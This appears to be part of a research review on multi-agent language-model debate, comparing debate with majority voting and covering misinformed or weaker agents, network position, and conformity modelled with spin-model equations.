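In the experiments, seven agents debated for up to ten rounds on six benchmarks, most of which test how well models judge responses. Debate beat the vote in 15 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, tied in one and lost in six. No agents reconsidered their answers alone for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from reading peers' answers and how much from extra attempts.

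Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, keep Choi and colleagues' model but change two parts of it. One is how the starting answers are chosen. To make the right answer more likely to be present, they draw a larger pool of samples and choose N answers that differ as much as possible, rather than taking the first N. They prove that this can't reduce the chance of success, provided that success never becomes less likely as the number of distinct starting answers grows.

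That condition can fail when the right answer is already common. If six of ten samples are right and the other four are all different, choosing five distinct answers leaves one right and four wrong. If agents with tallies of 3 for the right answer and 2 against it read these five, their belief in the right answer would drop from 0.6 to 0.4. If only one sample in ten is right, the selection helps because it keeps that answer and raises its share to at least 20%. This pattern fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that debate works better on harder datasets, where starting answers vary more.

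Their other change gives more weight to answers that agents hold with more confidence. Suppose the four peers in the earlier example have a weight of 0.8 when right and 0.4 when wrong. The expected belief then rises from 0.6 to about 0.65 in one round. The expected belief stays at 0.6 if confidence is unrelated to accuracy, and falls if wrong agents are more confident.

Without special training, agents' stated confidence may be a poor guide to whether they are right. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found that debating Qwen2.5-7B agents reported an average confidence of 97.9% on hard mathematics problems, but only 56.1% of their answers were right. Agents with right answers were only 2.4 percentage points more confident than those with wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues therefore train agents to report confidence that matches their accuracy and to use the confidence of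 others. They report that their methods beat ordinary debate and majority voting on six reasoning benchmarks. The training also rewards correct answers, so a fair test of discussion would compare it with a vote among the same trained agents.

### Agents that reconsider alone

Bertalanič and Fortuna compared debate with two controls that also gave agents extra attempts. In each group, ten copies of a model answered privately and then revised their answers twice. Debating agents read the answers and reasoning of their nine peers. Agents in one control saw only their own previous answer, and those in the other read reasoning about unrelated problems. GSM-Hard contains school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains multiple-choice questions in five difficult subjects, such as college physics.

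| Benchmark and model | Questions | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Own answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 1,017 | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 100 | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 100 | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |

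Debate scored below solitary revision in every row and used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The score differences for Llama weren't statistically significant. The margins of error for the smaller tests are too narrow because they were calculated as if three runs of the same 100 questions were 300 separate questions. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute most of Ministral's poor result to the limit on response length, since agents that read their peers' responses wrote longer ones and often reached the limit before answering.

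Without these controls, Qwen's gain on GSM-Hard would have been mistaken for a benefit of debate, because agents working alone improved just as much when asked to try again. Debate reached 58.8%, while a vote on the ten private answers could not have exceeded 39.7%, the share of problems on which at least one of them was right.

In the same experiment, debate sometimes made individual agents more accurate than solitary revision did, but made the vote less accurate. The accuracy figures that Bertalanič and Fortuna compare with stated confidence appear to be averages over individual agents. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's average was 56.1% after debate and 54.0% after solitary revision, but its vote was right 58.8% of the time after debate and 61.0% after solitary revision. Llama's average was also higher after debate (36.9%, compared with 32.2%) and its vote less accurate (39.3%, compared with 41.0%).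 Voting added seven points to Qwen's average accuracy when the agents had worked alone and less than three when they had debated. After debate, 83.5% of Qwen's agents agreed on the most common answer, compared with 73.0% after solitary revision, so the vote had fewer independent mistakes to cancel out.

### Unanimous wrong answers

*Who Convinced Whom?* studies smaller groups of three copies of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B. The questions test knowledge, moral judgement and the handling of unsafe requests. After three rounds, debate beat the vote on the private answers by 1.2 points for Qwen and Gemma and by 0.5 points for Llama, which is too small to distinguish from zero. These figures cover only non-numeric questions on which the program could read every initial and final answer. Including the rest raises the apparent gain to about three points, because unreadable answers were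 most common before the discussion and so counted mainly against the vote.

Debate had a larger effect on how often all three agents gave the same wrong answer. Compared with agents that reconsidered alone, debate raised this share by 3.1 percentage points for Qwen (from 6.6% to 9.8% of questions, with the difference calculated before rounding), 7.4 points for Llama (from 11.8% to 19.2%) and 3.6 points for Gemma. Qwen's debates ended with a wrong majority on 10.8% of questions. About nine in ten of these wrong majorities were unanimous, so a user who relied on disagreement between agents to spot errors would have missed them.

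When the initial majority was wrong, all three agents agreed on that same wrong answer after debate 76% of the time for both Qwen and Llama. When agents worked alone, this happened 54% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Llama. Discussion also led agents to agree on the right answer more often, which is why unanimous wrong answers could become more common without accuracy falling.

After three rounds of debate, all three models had an effective group size of 1.07, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.90. When agents reconsidered their answers alone, the correlation was about 0.65 for Qwen, 0.43 for Llama and 0.68 for Gemma. Shared difficulty explains some of this correlation, but the gap remained on questions where the agents had initially disagreed. After twelve rounds on those questions, debating groups had an effective size of 1.02 to 1.07, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents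 working alone. Hu and colleagues saw a similar convergence in groups of seven. By the second round on JudgeBench, a test of judging responses, the seven agents were usually all right or all wrong.

### Where interaction has helped

Gemini 2.0 Flash improved most consistently, scoring 0.8 to 4.1 points higher with debate than with a vote on each of Hu and colleagues' six benchmarks. LLMBar, another test of judging responses, was the only benchmark on which all four models improved. The table compares LLMBar with BIG-Bench, a collection of reasoning tasks.

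| Model | BIG-Bench: alone | Vote | Debate | LLMBar: alone | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 69.8% | 70.8% | 71.1% | 58.0% | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.4% | 76.6% | 72.2% | 65.6% | 66.2% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.7% | 81.8% | 74.0% | 59.7% | 60.3% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.7% | 81.5% | 82.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 81.8% |

Debate tended to help where voting had added little. On LLMBar, voting improved on a single agent by about one point at most, and debate added another one to four. On BIG-Bench, voting raised Qwen's and Llama's scores by two to three points, and debate then lowered them by four to eight. Choi and colleagues' results show a similar tendency, though formal logic is an exception. Voting raised Qwen's arithmetic score by almost 18 points, and debate erased all of that gain. Agents tend to make different mistakes in arithmetic, so a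 vote removes most of them. When agents make the same mistakes, a vote can't remove them, so there is less gain for debate to undo.

The evidence for gains is weaker outside the judging tasks. When Qwen2.5-7B agents had different personas, debate beat the vote by up to 1.8 points in professional medicine, or five of 272 questions. *Who Convinced Whom?* reports that Llama's accuracy rose from 73.9% to 78.1% on safety questions but fell from 75.7% to 71.6% on knowledge questions. It also reports a 15-point gain for Qwen3.5-9B on advanced academic problems. Unreadable private answers may have inflated that gain, which is hard to reconcile with the model's gain of only 1.1 points across all the paper's knowledge questions.

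Few of these gains clearly come from reading peers rather than from trying again. Li and colleagues found that much of the apparent benefit of peers in their debates came from breaking ties. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, debate did not clearly beat reconsidering alone for Qwen and Gemma. It did for Llama, but largely because Llama's accuracy fell when it reconsidered alone. Gemini 2.0 Flash is the best candidate for a real benefit from peers, but Hu and colleagues didn't test whether it would have done as well reconsidering alone, and the model is now several generations old.

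## Groups in which some members are misinformed or weaker

In most of the debates covered so far, all the agents in a group had the same information. In practice, one agent may have retrieved a false document, or may run on a weaker model than the others. The rest of the group might correct that agent or be misled by it.

### A false passage for some of three agents

Becker and colleagues tested groups of three copies of the same model (Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B). They gave a false passage to none, one, two or all three agents in a group. The agents answered 183 WinoGrande questions, which involve choosing between two options to fill a gap in a sentence, 114 questions about whether most people would consider an action ethical, and 98 questions that require linking several facts. All the misinformed agents in a group read the same passage, with no warning in the prompt that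 it might be false.

The passages mislead without stating the wrong answer. One question asks which country bordering Vietnam has the calling code 855. The answer is Cambodia, but the passage hints at Laos by describing a cultural exchange programme between Vietnam and the country with the code 856. The programme supposedly leads tourists to confuse the two codes.

Only the first speaker answered without reading anyone else. Each later speaker either agreed with the current draft or improved it, and the speaking order was the same every turn. Becker and colleagues randomly chose which agents received the passage, so a lone misinformed agent was equally likely to speak first, second or last. After three turns the agents voted. The researchers also scored each debate by consensus, meaning the last speaker's final answer.

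Most agents had read a peer's answer before giving their own, so these debates have no full set of independent answers to count. For comparison, Becker and colleagues drew three independent samples from the same model, gave the passage to as many of them as had received it in the debate, and took the majority answer. Without this comparison, a correct answer from a group with one misinformed agent could be credited to debate when the two unexposed agents had simply outnumbered the third.

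The debates used only the most misleading passages. Llama-3.3 wrote passages for 1,142 questions, and GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B judged whether each passage supported the wrong answer. The debate results cover the 395 questions whose passages both judges confirmed. On moral judgement, these passages lowered a single agent's accuracy by 57 to 81 percentage points, compared with 14 to 27 points for the rest. Both judges were also among the three models being tested.

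Over all the passages, confirmed or not, false and relevant text lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 points, depending on the model and task. Irrelevant or empty text of similar length rarely changed accuracy by more than 6 points. Whether a passage read like a rumour, propaganda or a plain statement also made little difference.

### From a misinformed minority to a misinformed majority

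The table shows accuracy on moral judgement for the matched vote and for debates that ended in a vote.

| Misinformed agents | Llama, matched vote | Llama, debate | GLM, matched vote | GLM, debate | GPT-OSS, matched vote | GPT-OSS, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5% | 90.4% | 88.6% | 87.7% | 86.8% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.7% | 80.7% | 85.1% | 77.8% | 84.8% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 35.1% | 56.1% | 38.6% | 59.6% | 38.6% | 52.6% |
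| 3 | 32.2% | 43.3% | 20.2% | 44.2% | 30.1% | 43.0% |

Debate was 7 to 12 points worse than the matched vote with one misinformed agent, but 11 to 24 points better with two or three. Going from one misinformed agent to two lowered the matched vote's score by about 50 points and the debates' scores by 18 to 25.

The matched vote falls so steeply because samples that read the same passage tend to be wrong on the same questions. Llama's samples were right 88.6% of the time without the passage and 32.6% with it. If their errors were independent, a vote with two misinformed samples would be right about 50% of the time, and the threshold f* for a large group would be 69%. The actual vote was right only 35.1% of the time, close to the accuracy of a single misinformed sample.

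The other two tasks show a similar reversal for GLM and GPT-OSS. The figures are debate accuracy minus matched-vote accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model and task | 1 misinformed | 2 misinformed | 3 misinformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, linked facts | −4 | −1 | +6 |
| Llama, WinoGrande | −8 | −7 | −7 |
| GLM, linked facts | +1 | +19 | +18 |
| GLM, WinoGrande | −2 | +14 | +5 |
| GPT-OSS, linked facts | 0 | +13 | +11 |
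| GPT-OSS, WinoGrande | −6 | +12 | +10 |

Llama is the exception. Its debates did worse than the matched vote on WinoGrande however many agents had read the passage, and did better on linked facts only when all three had read it. With one misinformed agent, debate was not significantly better than the matched vote for any model or task, although it used roughly ten times as many tokens. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. On moral judgement with one misinformed agent, only GPT-OSS's loss of 12 points remains significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

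The reversal was larger under consensus. With one misinformed agent, debates on moral judgement scored 15 to 20 points below the matched vote, mainly because the misinformed agent sometimes spoke last and so decided the answer. With a misinformed majority, consensus beat the matched vote by up to 29 points. Becker and colleagues therefore recommend voting when a minority is misinformed and consensus when a majority is, but it is seldom clear which case applies.

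Neither rule came close to restoring the lost accuracy. When all three agents had the false passage, debates that ended in a vote were still 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single sample generated without it.

Debate beat the matched vote even when all three agents were misinformed, so the gain can't come only from unexposed agents correcting the others. One agent may have rejected the passage and persuaded its peers. But debating agents also had at least three turns to reconsider, while each sample in the matched vote had one attempt, and no comparison group reconsidered alone. The debate prompt also included the passage in the description of the agent's role, which may have made it less influential than in the matched vote, where it was presented as information for the task.

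### Five agents and the missing cliff

Becker and colleagues also ran five-agent debates on the 183 WinoGrande questions, with every possible number of misinformed agents.

| Misinformed agents | Llama, vote | Llama, consensus | GLM, vote | GLM, consensus | GPT-OSS, vote | GPT-OSS, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.7% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 84.7% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 78.1% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 77.6% | 75.4% |
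| 2 | 65.0% | 63.9% | 59.0% | 66.1% | 66.7% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 62.3% | 63.4% | 45.4% | 51.9% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 52.5% | 55.7% | 45.4% | 56.8% | 54.6% | 62.3% |
| 5 | 49.7% | 52.5% | 36.6% | 44.3% | 51.4% | 57.9% |

Accuracy doesn't drop sharply when a third misinformed agent turns the misinformed minority into a majority. Only GLM's accuracy falls most between two and three misinformed agents. For Llama and GPT-OSS, the third lowers the vote's accuracy by less than 3 points. Averaged over the three models, each additional misinformed agent lowers the vote's accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and the second lowers it most. Each figure comes from a single run with a margin of error of about 7 points, so the data are consistent with a slightly steeper drop at the third agent, but not with a collapse like that of the matched vote on moral judgement.

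The slope is gentler partly because the passages were less effective on WinoGrande, where 58% of Llama's samples were still correct after it read them. Discussion also seems to make accuracy fall more gradually as the number of misinformed agents rises. In three-agent groups on the same questions, the second misinformed agent lowered the matched vote's accuracy by 31 points for GLM and 33 for GPT-OSS, compared with 14 and 15 points in the debates. The matched votes cover only three-agent groups, so applying this explanation to groups of five is an inference.

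(GLM's low vote with no misinformed agents is mostly a technical matter. When the program couldn't read an agent's final answer, that agent's vote was lost, which affected consensus less.)

### Frequent dissent and the last word

In the five-agent debates, an unexposed majority usually outvoted the misinformed agents rather than correcting them. Of the misinformed agents that gave a wrong answer in the first turn, only 10% to 36% ended with the right one, depending on the model and the group's make-up. For Llama, the share rose from 15% with two unexposed peers to 36% with four. The number of unexposed peers had no such clear effect for the other two models.

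A misinformed agent can also mislead the others. In three-agent debates on moral judgement with one misinformed agent, the share of unexposed agents holding the wrong answer rose from 16% in the first turn to 26–31% in the third. Among misinformed agents, the share fell from 53–64% to 31–47%, so the overall share of wrong answers stayed at roughly 30%. The vote still became less accurate because more of the mistakes fell on the same questions. Similarly, in Choi and colleagues' model, discussion leaves average accuracy unchanged but makes errors more correlated.

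The misinformed agents weren't especially persuasive. On moral judgement, an unexposed agent that disagreed with the misinformed agent in the first turn had adopted its answer by the second in 20% to 25% of cases, compared with 48% to 50% when the disagreement was with another unexposed agent. By the third turn the difference was no longer clear. The comparison doesn't isolate persuasiveness, because an unexposed dissenter was usually right and the misinformed agent was usually wrong.

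Misinformed agents did more damage because they disagreed more often. Across tasks, they disagreed with a peer in 50% to 93% of cases, compared with 7% to 39% for unexposed agents. For example, a misinformed agent that disagrees with a peer 70% of the time and persuades it in 22% of those cases would change the peer's answer 15% of the time overall. An unexposed agent that disagrees 15% of the time and persuades the peer in 49% of those cases would change its answer 7% of the time, even though it is more than twice as persuasive when it disagrees.

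Speaking order also mattered. Unexposed agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in at most 17% of cases when it spoke first, but in 24% to 62% when it spoke last. The last speaker's answer becomes the starting draft for the next turn. Part of the gap may also come from the measurement, because Becker and colleagues counted only peers that still disagreed at the end of the first turn. When the misinformed agent spoke first, those peers had already read and rejected its answer.

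Speaking order can easily be mistaken for persuasiveness. In an earlier set of debates, the misinformed agent always spoke last, and on the linked-fact questions Llama agents adopted its answer 60 percentage points more often than another dissenting peer's. That advantage disappeared once the misinformed agent's position varied.

True information spread more easily than false information on WinoGrande. Giving a helpful true passage to one agent produced 48% to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three, while giving a false passage to one agent produced 25% to 28% of the corresponding loss. The difference was smaller on linked facts, and there was none for GLM there.

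### A one-sentence warning

Becker and colleagues then added a sentence to every agent's instructions, warning that any extra information might be wrong and telling agents to check it against their own knowledge and the task. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the exception being Llama on linked facts. Accuracy rose by up to 18 points under voting and 28 under consensus.

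When only one agent was misinformed, the warning helped by 6 to 10 points on WinoGrande and, for GPT-OSS, on moral judgement. In the other cases, the agents not exposed to the misinformation were a majority and already decided the vote.

A warning of this kind could also make agents distrust true information. Under voting, when the passage was true or there was no passage, accuracy changed by between −6 and +3 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Becker and colleagues conclude that developers can use the warning without knowing whether the information is reliable. The evidence for this is limited, because with around a hundred questions per task, the tests could easily miss a real loss of a few points. The warning still adds very little computation, since it requires no additional responses from the model.

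In a more elaborate safeguard, an extra agent read the whole debate before the vote and listed claims that the question didn't support. Its report changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy, and on moral judgement it lowered accuracy by 7 points for Llama and 8 for GLM. The report came after the agents had finished their discussion, whereas the warning was in their prompts from the start.

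### Strong and weak models in one group

A weaker model makes more mistakes and may be worse at recognising good arguments, but it has no false passage to pass on. Wynn and colleagues combined GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in groups of three, which debated for two rounds. They used 100 questions on each benchmark and repeated the experiment five times. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of a vote on the private answers, then the accuracy of a vote after debate.

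| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8% → 74.0% | 82.6% → 81.0% | 93.6% → 94.6% |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
| 1 of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |
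| 3 Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |

Debate lowered accuracy in 15 of the 21 results for mixed groups. Many of the changes were within the margin of error, but the group of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent lost 7 to 8 points on every benchmark, even though Llama, the stronger model, was in the majority.

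The weaker member accounted for only part of the loss. Three Llama agents also lost 3 to 4 points when they debated one another, and replacing one of them with a Mistral agent roughly doubled that loss. Two GPT agents with a Mistral agent lost at most 2 points. Three Mistral agents ended at 24.4% on MMLU, about chance for four-option questions, so unreadable answers may have contributed to some of the worst results.

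Weaker agents sometimes benefited from a stronger one. With one GPT agent and two Llama agents, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 88.4% to 92.8%. But GPT-4o-mini alone scored 93.2%, and no mixed group clearly beat it on any of the three benchmarks. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not apply to groups of much stronger ones.

Wynn and colleagues also tried to stop agents from giving up right answers. In the prompt, they promised agents a payoff for each correct answer and told them to maximise it. Agents abandoned right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. The warning in Becker and colleagues' debates may have worked better because it identified which material to doubt, while the promised payoff did not help agents tell good arguments from bad ones.

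### Stubborn agents at the hubs of a network

When agents read only their neighbours in a network, an agent's influence depends on how many others read it. Regan, Gournail and Oka (2024), in *Problem-Solving in Language Model Networks*, tested this with 25 GPT-3.5-Turbo agents, which spent four rounds on each of 100 high-school mathematics questions. Some networks were scale-free, meaning a few agents, the hubs, had many neighbours while most had few.

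In some runs, two of the 25 agents were stubborn. Regan and colleagues assigned them an answer, had them write a justification for it, and kept their response fixed in every round. They call these agents "biased", but they didn't mean that the agents favored a particular option on every question. The final vote excluded the stubborn agents, so they could affect the result only by influencing others.

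| Stubborn agents | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.8% |
| Two hubs, right answer | 88.1% |
| Two hubs, wrong answer | 43.8% |
| Two agents at the edge, right answer | 65.7% |
| Two agents at the edge, wrong answer | 64.9% |

Two wrong agents at hubs lowered the group's accuracy by 21 points, while two at the edge had no measurable effect. These stubborn agents had no vote, so the whole loss came from other agents giving wrong answers. In the group with wrong hubs, accuracy rose from 50% in the first round as agents reconsidered and right answers spread, and began to fall only after the second round.

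In networks of GPT-3.5-Turbo agents with randomly placed connections, an agent with the right answer whose neighbours were all wrong had only about a 30% chance of still being right in the next round. This corruption rate of about 70% is far higher than most rates measured in newer models, so a wrong hub might have less effect today. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that position still matters in newer models, although in their results the advantage came from speaking last rather than from having more readers.

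Regan and colleagues suggest putting stronger models at the hubs and cheaper ones at the edge, but they didn't test this. Roughly estimated from their figures, the group's accuracy is about 88.1q + 43.8(1 − q) per cent if both hubs are stubborn and are right together on a share q of the questions. With hubs that are right 60% of the time, the group would reach about 70%, so the other agents would improve accuracy. But if the hubs are right 90% of the time, the group would reach only about 84%, and asking the hub model alone would be more accurate.

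## How conformity turns a small shared bias into consensus

A group can also settle on a wrong answer when none of its members is misinformed or stubborn, if all the agents lean slightly towards that answer and tend to follow one another. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) describes this process with a spin model, which physicists developed to explain how the atoms in a magnet align. In this model, a weak shared preference has a modest effect when conformity is low, but above a certain level of conformity it can lead nearly the whole group to choose the same option.

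### The spin model

Code the two options as +1 and −1, and let m be the average of the agents' answers. If 60% of the agents choose +1 and 40% choose −1, m is 0.2. In each round, every agent sees the group's answers and chooses +1 with probability

1/(1 + exp(−2(Jm + h))),

where J is the strength of conformity and h is a bias towards +1 that all the agents share. More noise in the agents' choices means smaller values of both J and h. The average answer under these probabilities is tanh(Jm + h), so in a very large group

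m(next) = tanh(Jm + h).

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1 with a slope of 1 at zero. Under the formula, each additional peer on one side multiplies the odds of choosing that side by the same factor, as in Estornell and Liu's account of repeated messages.

Without a shared bias (h = 0), a group that splits 60 to 40 moves to about 58 to 42 in the next round if J is 0.8, and to 65 to 35 if J is 1.5. The boundary is J = 1, below which a small lead shrinks and above which it grows. Below the boundary, the only resting point, where m stops changing, is an even split at m = 0. At J = 1.5 an even split is unstable, and the group moves to one of two resting points near m = ±0.86, where 93% of the agents agree. Choi and colleagues' tally model lies on the boundary, because a lead in that model neither grows nor shrinks on average.

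Now let h be 0.1, so an agent on its own chooses the favoured option 55% of the time. The table shows the share of agents that choose it in a very large group.

| Round | J = 0.8 | J = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Private answers | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 59% | 62% |
| 2 | 62% | 72% |
| 3 | 64% | 82% |
| 4 | 66% | 89% |
| 5 | 67% | 93% |
| Resting point | 70% (m = 0.39) | 95% (m = 0.89) |

With weak conformity, the size of the bias matters a great deal. If h is only 0.01, the group at J = 0.8 comes to rest with 52% on the favoured side. At J = 1.5 the same tiny bias still leads to a 93% majority, because conformity does nearly all the work and the bias only decides which side wins. (At J = 1.5, a group that starts far enough on the other side can also settle against the bias. The next section covers such starting shares.)

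### Temperature, links and the number of peers

Okawa replaces J and h with quantities that a developer can set or estimate. In simplified notation, the equation becomes

m(next) = tanh((λρNm + H)/T) + random error.

Here λ is the conformity of a single agent towards a single peer, N is the number of agents, and T is the sampling temperature. H combines the shared bias with any pull towards the right answer. The symbol ρ means link density in this equation, the share of the other agents whose answers an agent can see, and has nothing to do with error correlation. (λ is also unrelated to the hidden-score correlation in the section on correlated errors.)

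λρN/T takes the place of J, so Okawa's approximate threshold for biased consensus is λρN/T ≈ 1. If ten agents all see one another, with λ = 0.1 and a temperature of 0.5, λρN/T is 2 and the group amplifies small leads. Raising the temperature to 1.25 lowers λρN/T to 0.8, while keeping it at 0.5 and cutting half of the links lowers λρN/T to 1. H is also divided by the temperature, so raising the temperature weakens both the bias and the conformity.

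According to this threshold, doubling the number of agents has the same effect on conformity as halving the temperature. That holds only if agents respond to the number of peers on each side. If they respond to the share, as in the textbook version that Okawa starts from, the threshold doesn't depend on N, and a six-to-four split and a sixty-to-forty split would influence an agent equally. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, fit the share version to language models, with a threshold at J = 1. They find that J tends to fall in large groups, which a later section discusses.

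### Why small groups show a crossover

In an infinitely large group without bias, the resting lead is zero up to J = 1 and then rises steeply. Small groups don't behave this way because chance alone produces large leads. Ten agents that choose by coin toss have an average lead |m| of 0.25, and three have an average lead of 0.5. The random error in Okawa's equation is about 1/√(ρN), so it is larger in small groups and in groups with few links.

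The table gives the long-run average of |m| in the model without bias, when all the agents see one another and revise at once.

| J | 10 agents | 1,000 agents | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

With ten agents, the lead grows gradually over the whole range, with no abrupt change at J = 1. Most debates have between three and ten agents, so they can show only this kind of gradual crossover. A small group can also switch sides by chance, whereas an infinite group above the threshold stays where it is. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling (2026)* makes the same point for the share version, where the threshold stays at J = 1 for every group size and small groups only make the transition less sharp.

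A shared bias smooths the change too, even in an infinite group. With h = 0.1, the final lead in a group that starts from its private answers increases continuously from 0.39 to 0.89 as J rises from 0.8 to 1.5. Strictly, the phase transition at J = 1 exists only when h is zero, but Okawa's experiments deliberately include a bias.

### Experiments without a right answer

Okawa tested 11 models on two tasks that have no correct answer. The models were three versions of GPT-4.1, three of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek V3, two Mistral models and two versions of Qwen3-235B. In one task, agents chose between two symbols, such as O and I. In the other, they assigned jobs, such as coordinating a security detail and arranging food, to Jane or John. After the first round, each agent saw only a list of the others' answers and an instruction to update its own, so agents couldn't persuade one another with reasons.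 Okawa could also add an artificial bias by directly raising the probability that the model would produce one of the options.

Even a small added bias led to nearly unanimous groups at low temperatures, but at high temperatures it took a large one. On the job-assignment task, groups of Llama-3.1-405B agents came close to full agreement within a few rounds. Okawa also estimated each model's conformity and bias from the round-by-round changes in m. With these estimates, the equation predicted the final lead of 11-agent groups at a temperature of 1.2 mostly within experimental error. This shows that the equation can summarise the debates, but a model with two parameters fitted to the same kind of debate is likely to do so.

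Mixed groups are a harder test of the theory. Okawa estimated the parameters of GPT-4.1, Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek V3 from single-model groups, then used them to predict closely how groups of all three would behave. As Okawa varied the added bias, m ended between −0.7 and 0.5 in the single-model groups and between −0.5 and 0.2 in the mixed ones. In the spin model, mixing makes the outcome less extreme because agents with different biases and levels of conformity respond less sharply as a group. However, an average of three different models will normally be less extreme than the most extreme of them, even if the agents never read one another's answers. The narrower range is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than the accuracy of the predictions.

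Agreement also weakened when each agent saw fewer peers, and when Okawa let the models sample from a wider set of words (a higher "top-p"), which adds randomness. Both results fit the equation. Prompts that make agents more sycophantic should raise λ and strengthen consensus, but Okawa lists them among four changes that all reduce it. Okawa also writes in one place that showing agents' confidence lowers conformity, and in another that it raises conformity. These two experiments can't count as confirmation of the equation until someone resolves the contradictions.

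Which agents are linked can matter as well as how many links there are. In Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, pairs of neighbouring agents debated whether the ship of Theseus is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. Agents converged more easily when many of their links led to agents with different opinions, while separate opinions could survive when most links joined agents that already agreed. The results also differed between the two models in the study. A developer who removes links might reduce agreement across the group but leave small clusters that agree internally, which the average m would not reveal.

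### Investment advice and judging

Okawa also tried two tasks that were more realistic, each with seven rounds of debate. In the first, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents proposed how to invest $10,000 in five assets. Okawa measured bias as the share of the money in US assets, and performance as the return compared with a global stock fund. In the second, six agents judged which chatbot response was better in each of 148 pairs of one GPT-3.5 response and one GPT-4 response. All six judges were copies of either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and Okawa measured bias as how far they favoured their own model's responses.

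At a temperature of 0.1, the groups settled on a biased answer within one or two rounds. They were less biased at higher temperatures and performed better than they did below 0.5. But the investment result is weak evidence about the quality of the advice, because the returns cover only about five weeks, from 7 December 2025 to 12 January 2026. If US stocks had done well in those weeks, the same biased advice would have seemed good.

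The theory suggests that groups of agents with different temperatures should also be less prone to biased consensus. Okawa compared these mixed groups with groups whose agents all had a temperature of 1.5. For the bias measures, lower is better.

| Measure | Same temperature | Mixed temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, bias | 0.918 ± 0.010 | 0.898 ± 0.010 |
| Investment, return above market | 1.52 ± 0.11 | 1.61 ± 0.12 |
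| Judging, bias | 0.895 ± 0.038 | 0.876 ± 0.003 |
| Judging, performance | 0.869 ± 0.010 | 0.878 ± 0.015 |

All four differences favour the mixtures, but none is clearly larger than chance would produce. If the runs are independent, the drop in investment bias is about one and a half times its standard error, and each of the other three differences is about half its standard error. According to the paper, the mixed groups also differed in size from the original groups, with six agents instead of ten for investment and ten instead of six for judging.

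### What temperature changes

Temperature is an imperfect measure of noise because it also changes how often an agent gives its most likely answer when it works alone. For an answer of one word or symbol, dividing the model's scores by T raises the odds between any two answers to the power 1/T. An agent that picks O 55% of the time at a temperature of 1 will pick it 88% of the time at 0.1. Eleven such agents would have an average m of 0.76 without reading one another's answers, so near-unanimity at low temperature doesn't by itself demonstrate conformity.

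Okawa's equation allows for this, since T also divides the bias. The increase in bias over successive rounds is better evidence that the agents influence one another. But Okawa doesn't compare the debates with agents that reconsider alone, so part of the increase may come from second attempts.

De Marzo and colleagues found that temperature hardly affects conformity. Their agents, mostly GPT, Claude and Llama models from 2023 and 2024, saw a list of 50 agents' opinions and picked the one they wanted to support. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.6 or 1.0 made no substantial difference to how often an agent joined the majority. If conformity were inversely proportional to temperature, the increase to 1.0 would have cut it to a fifth.

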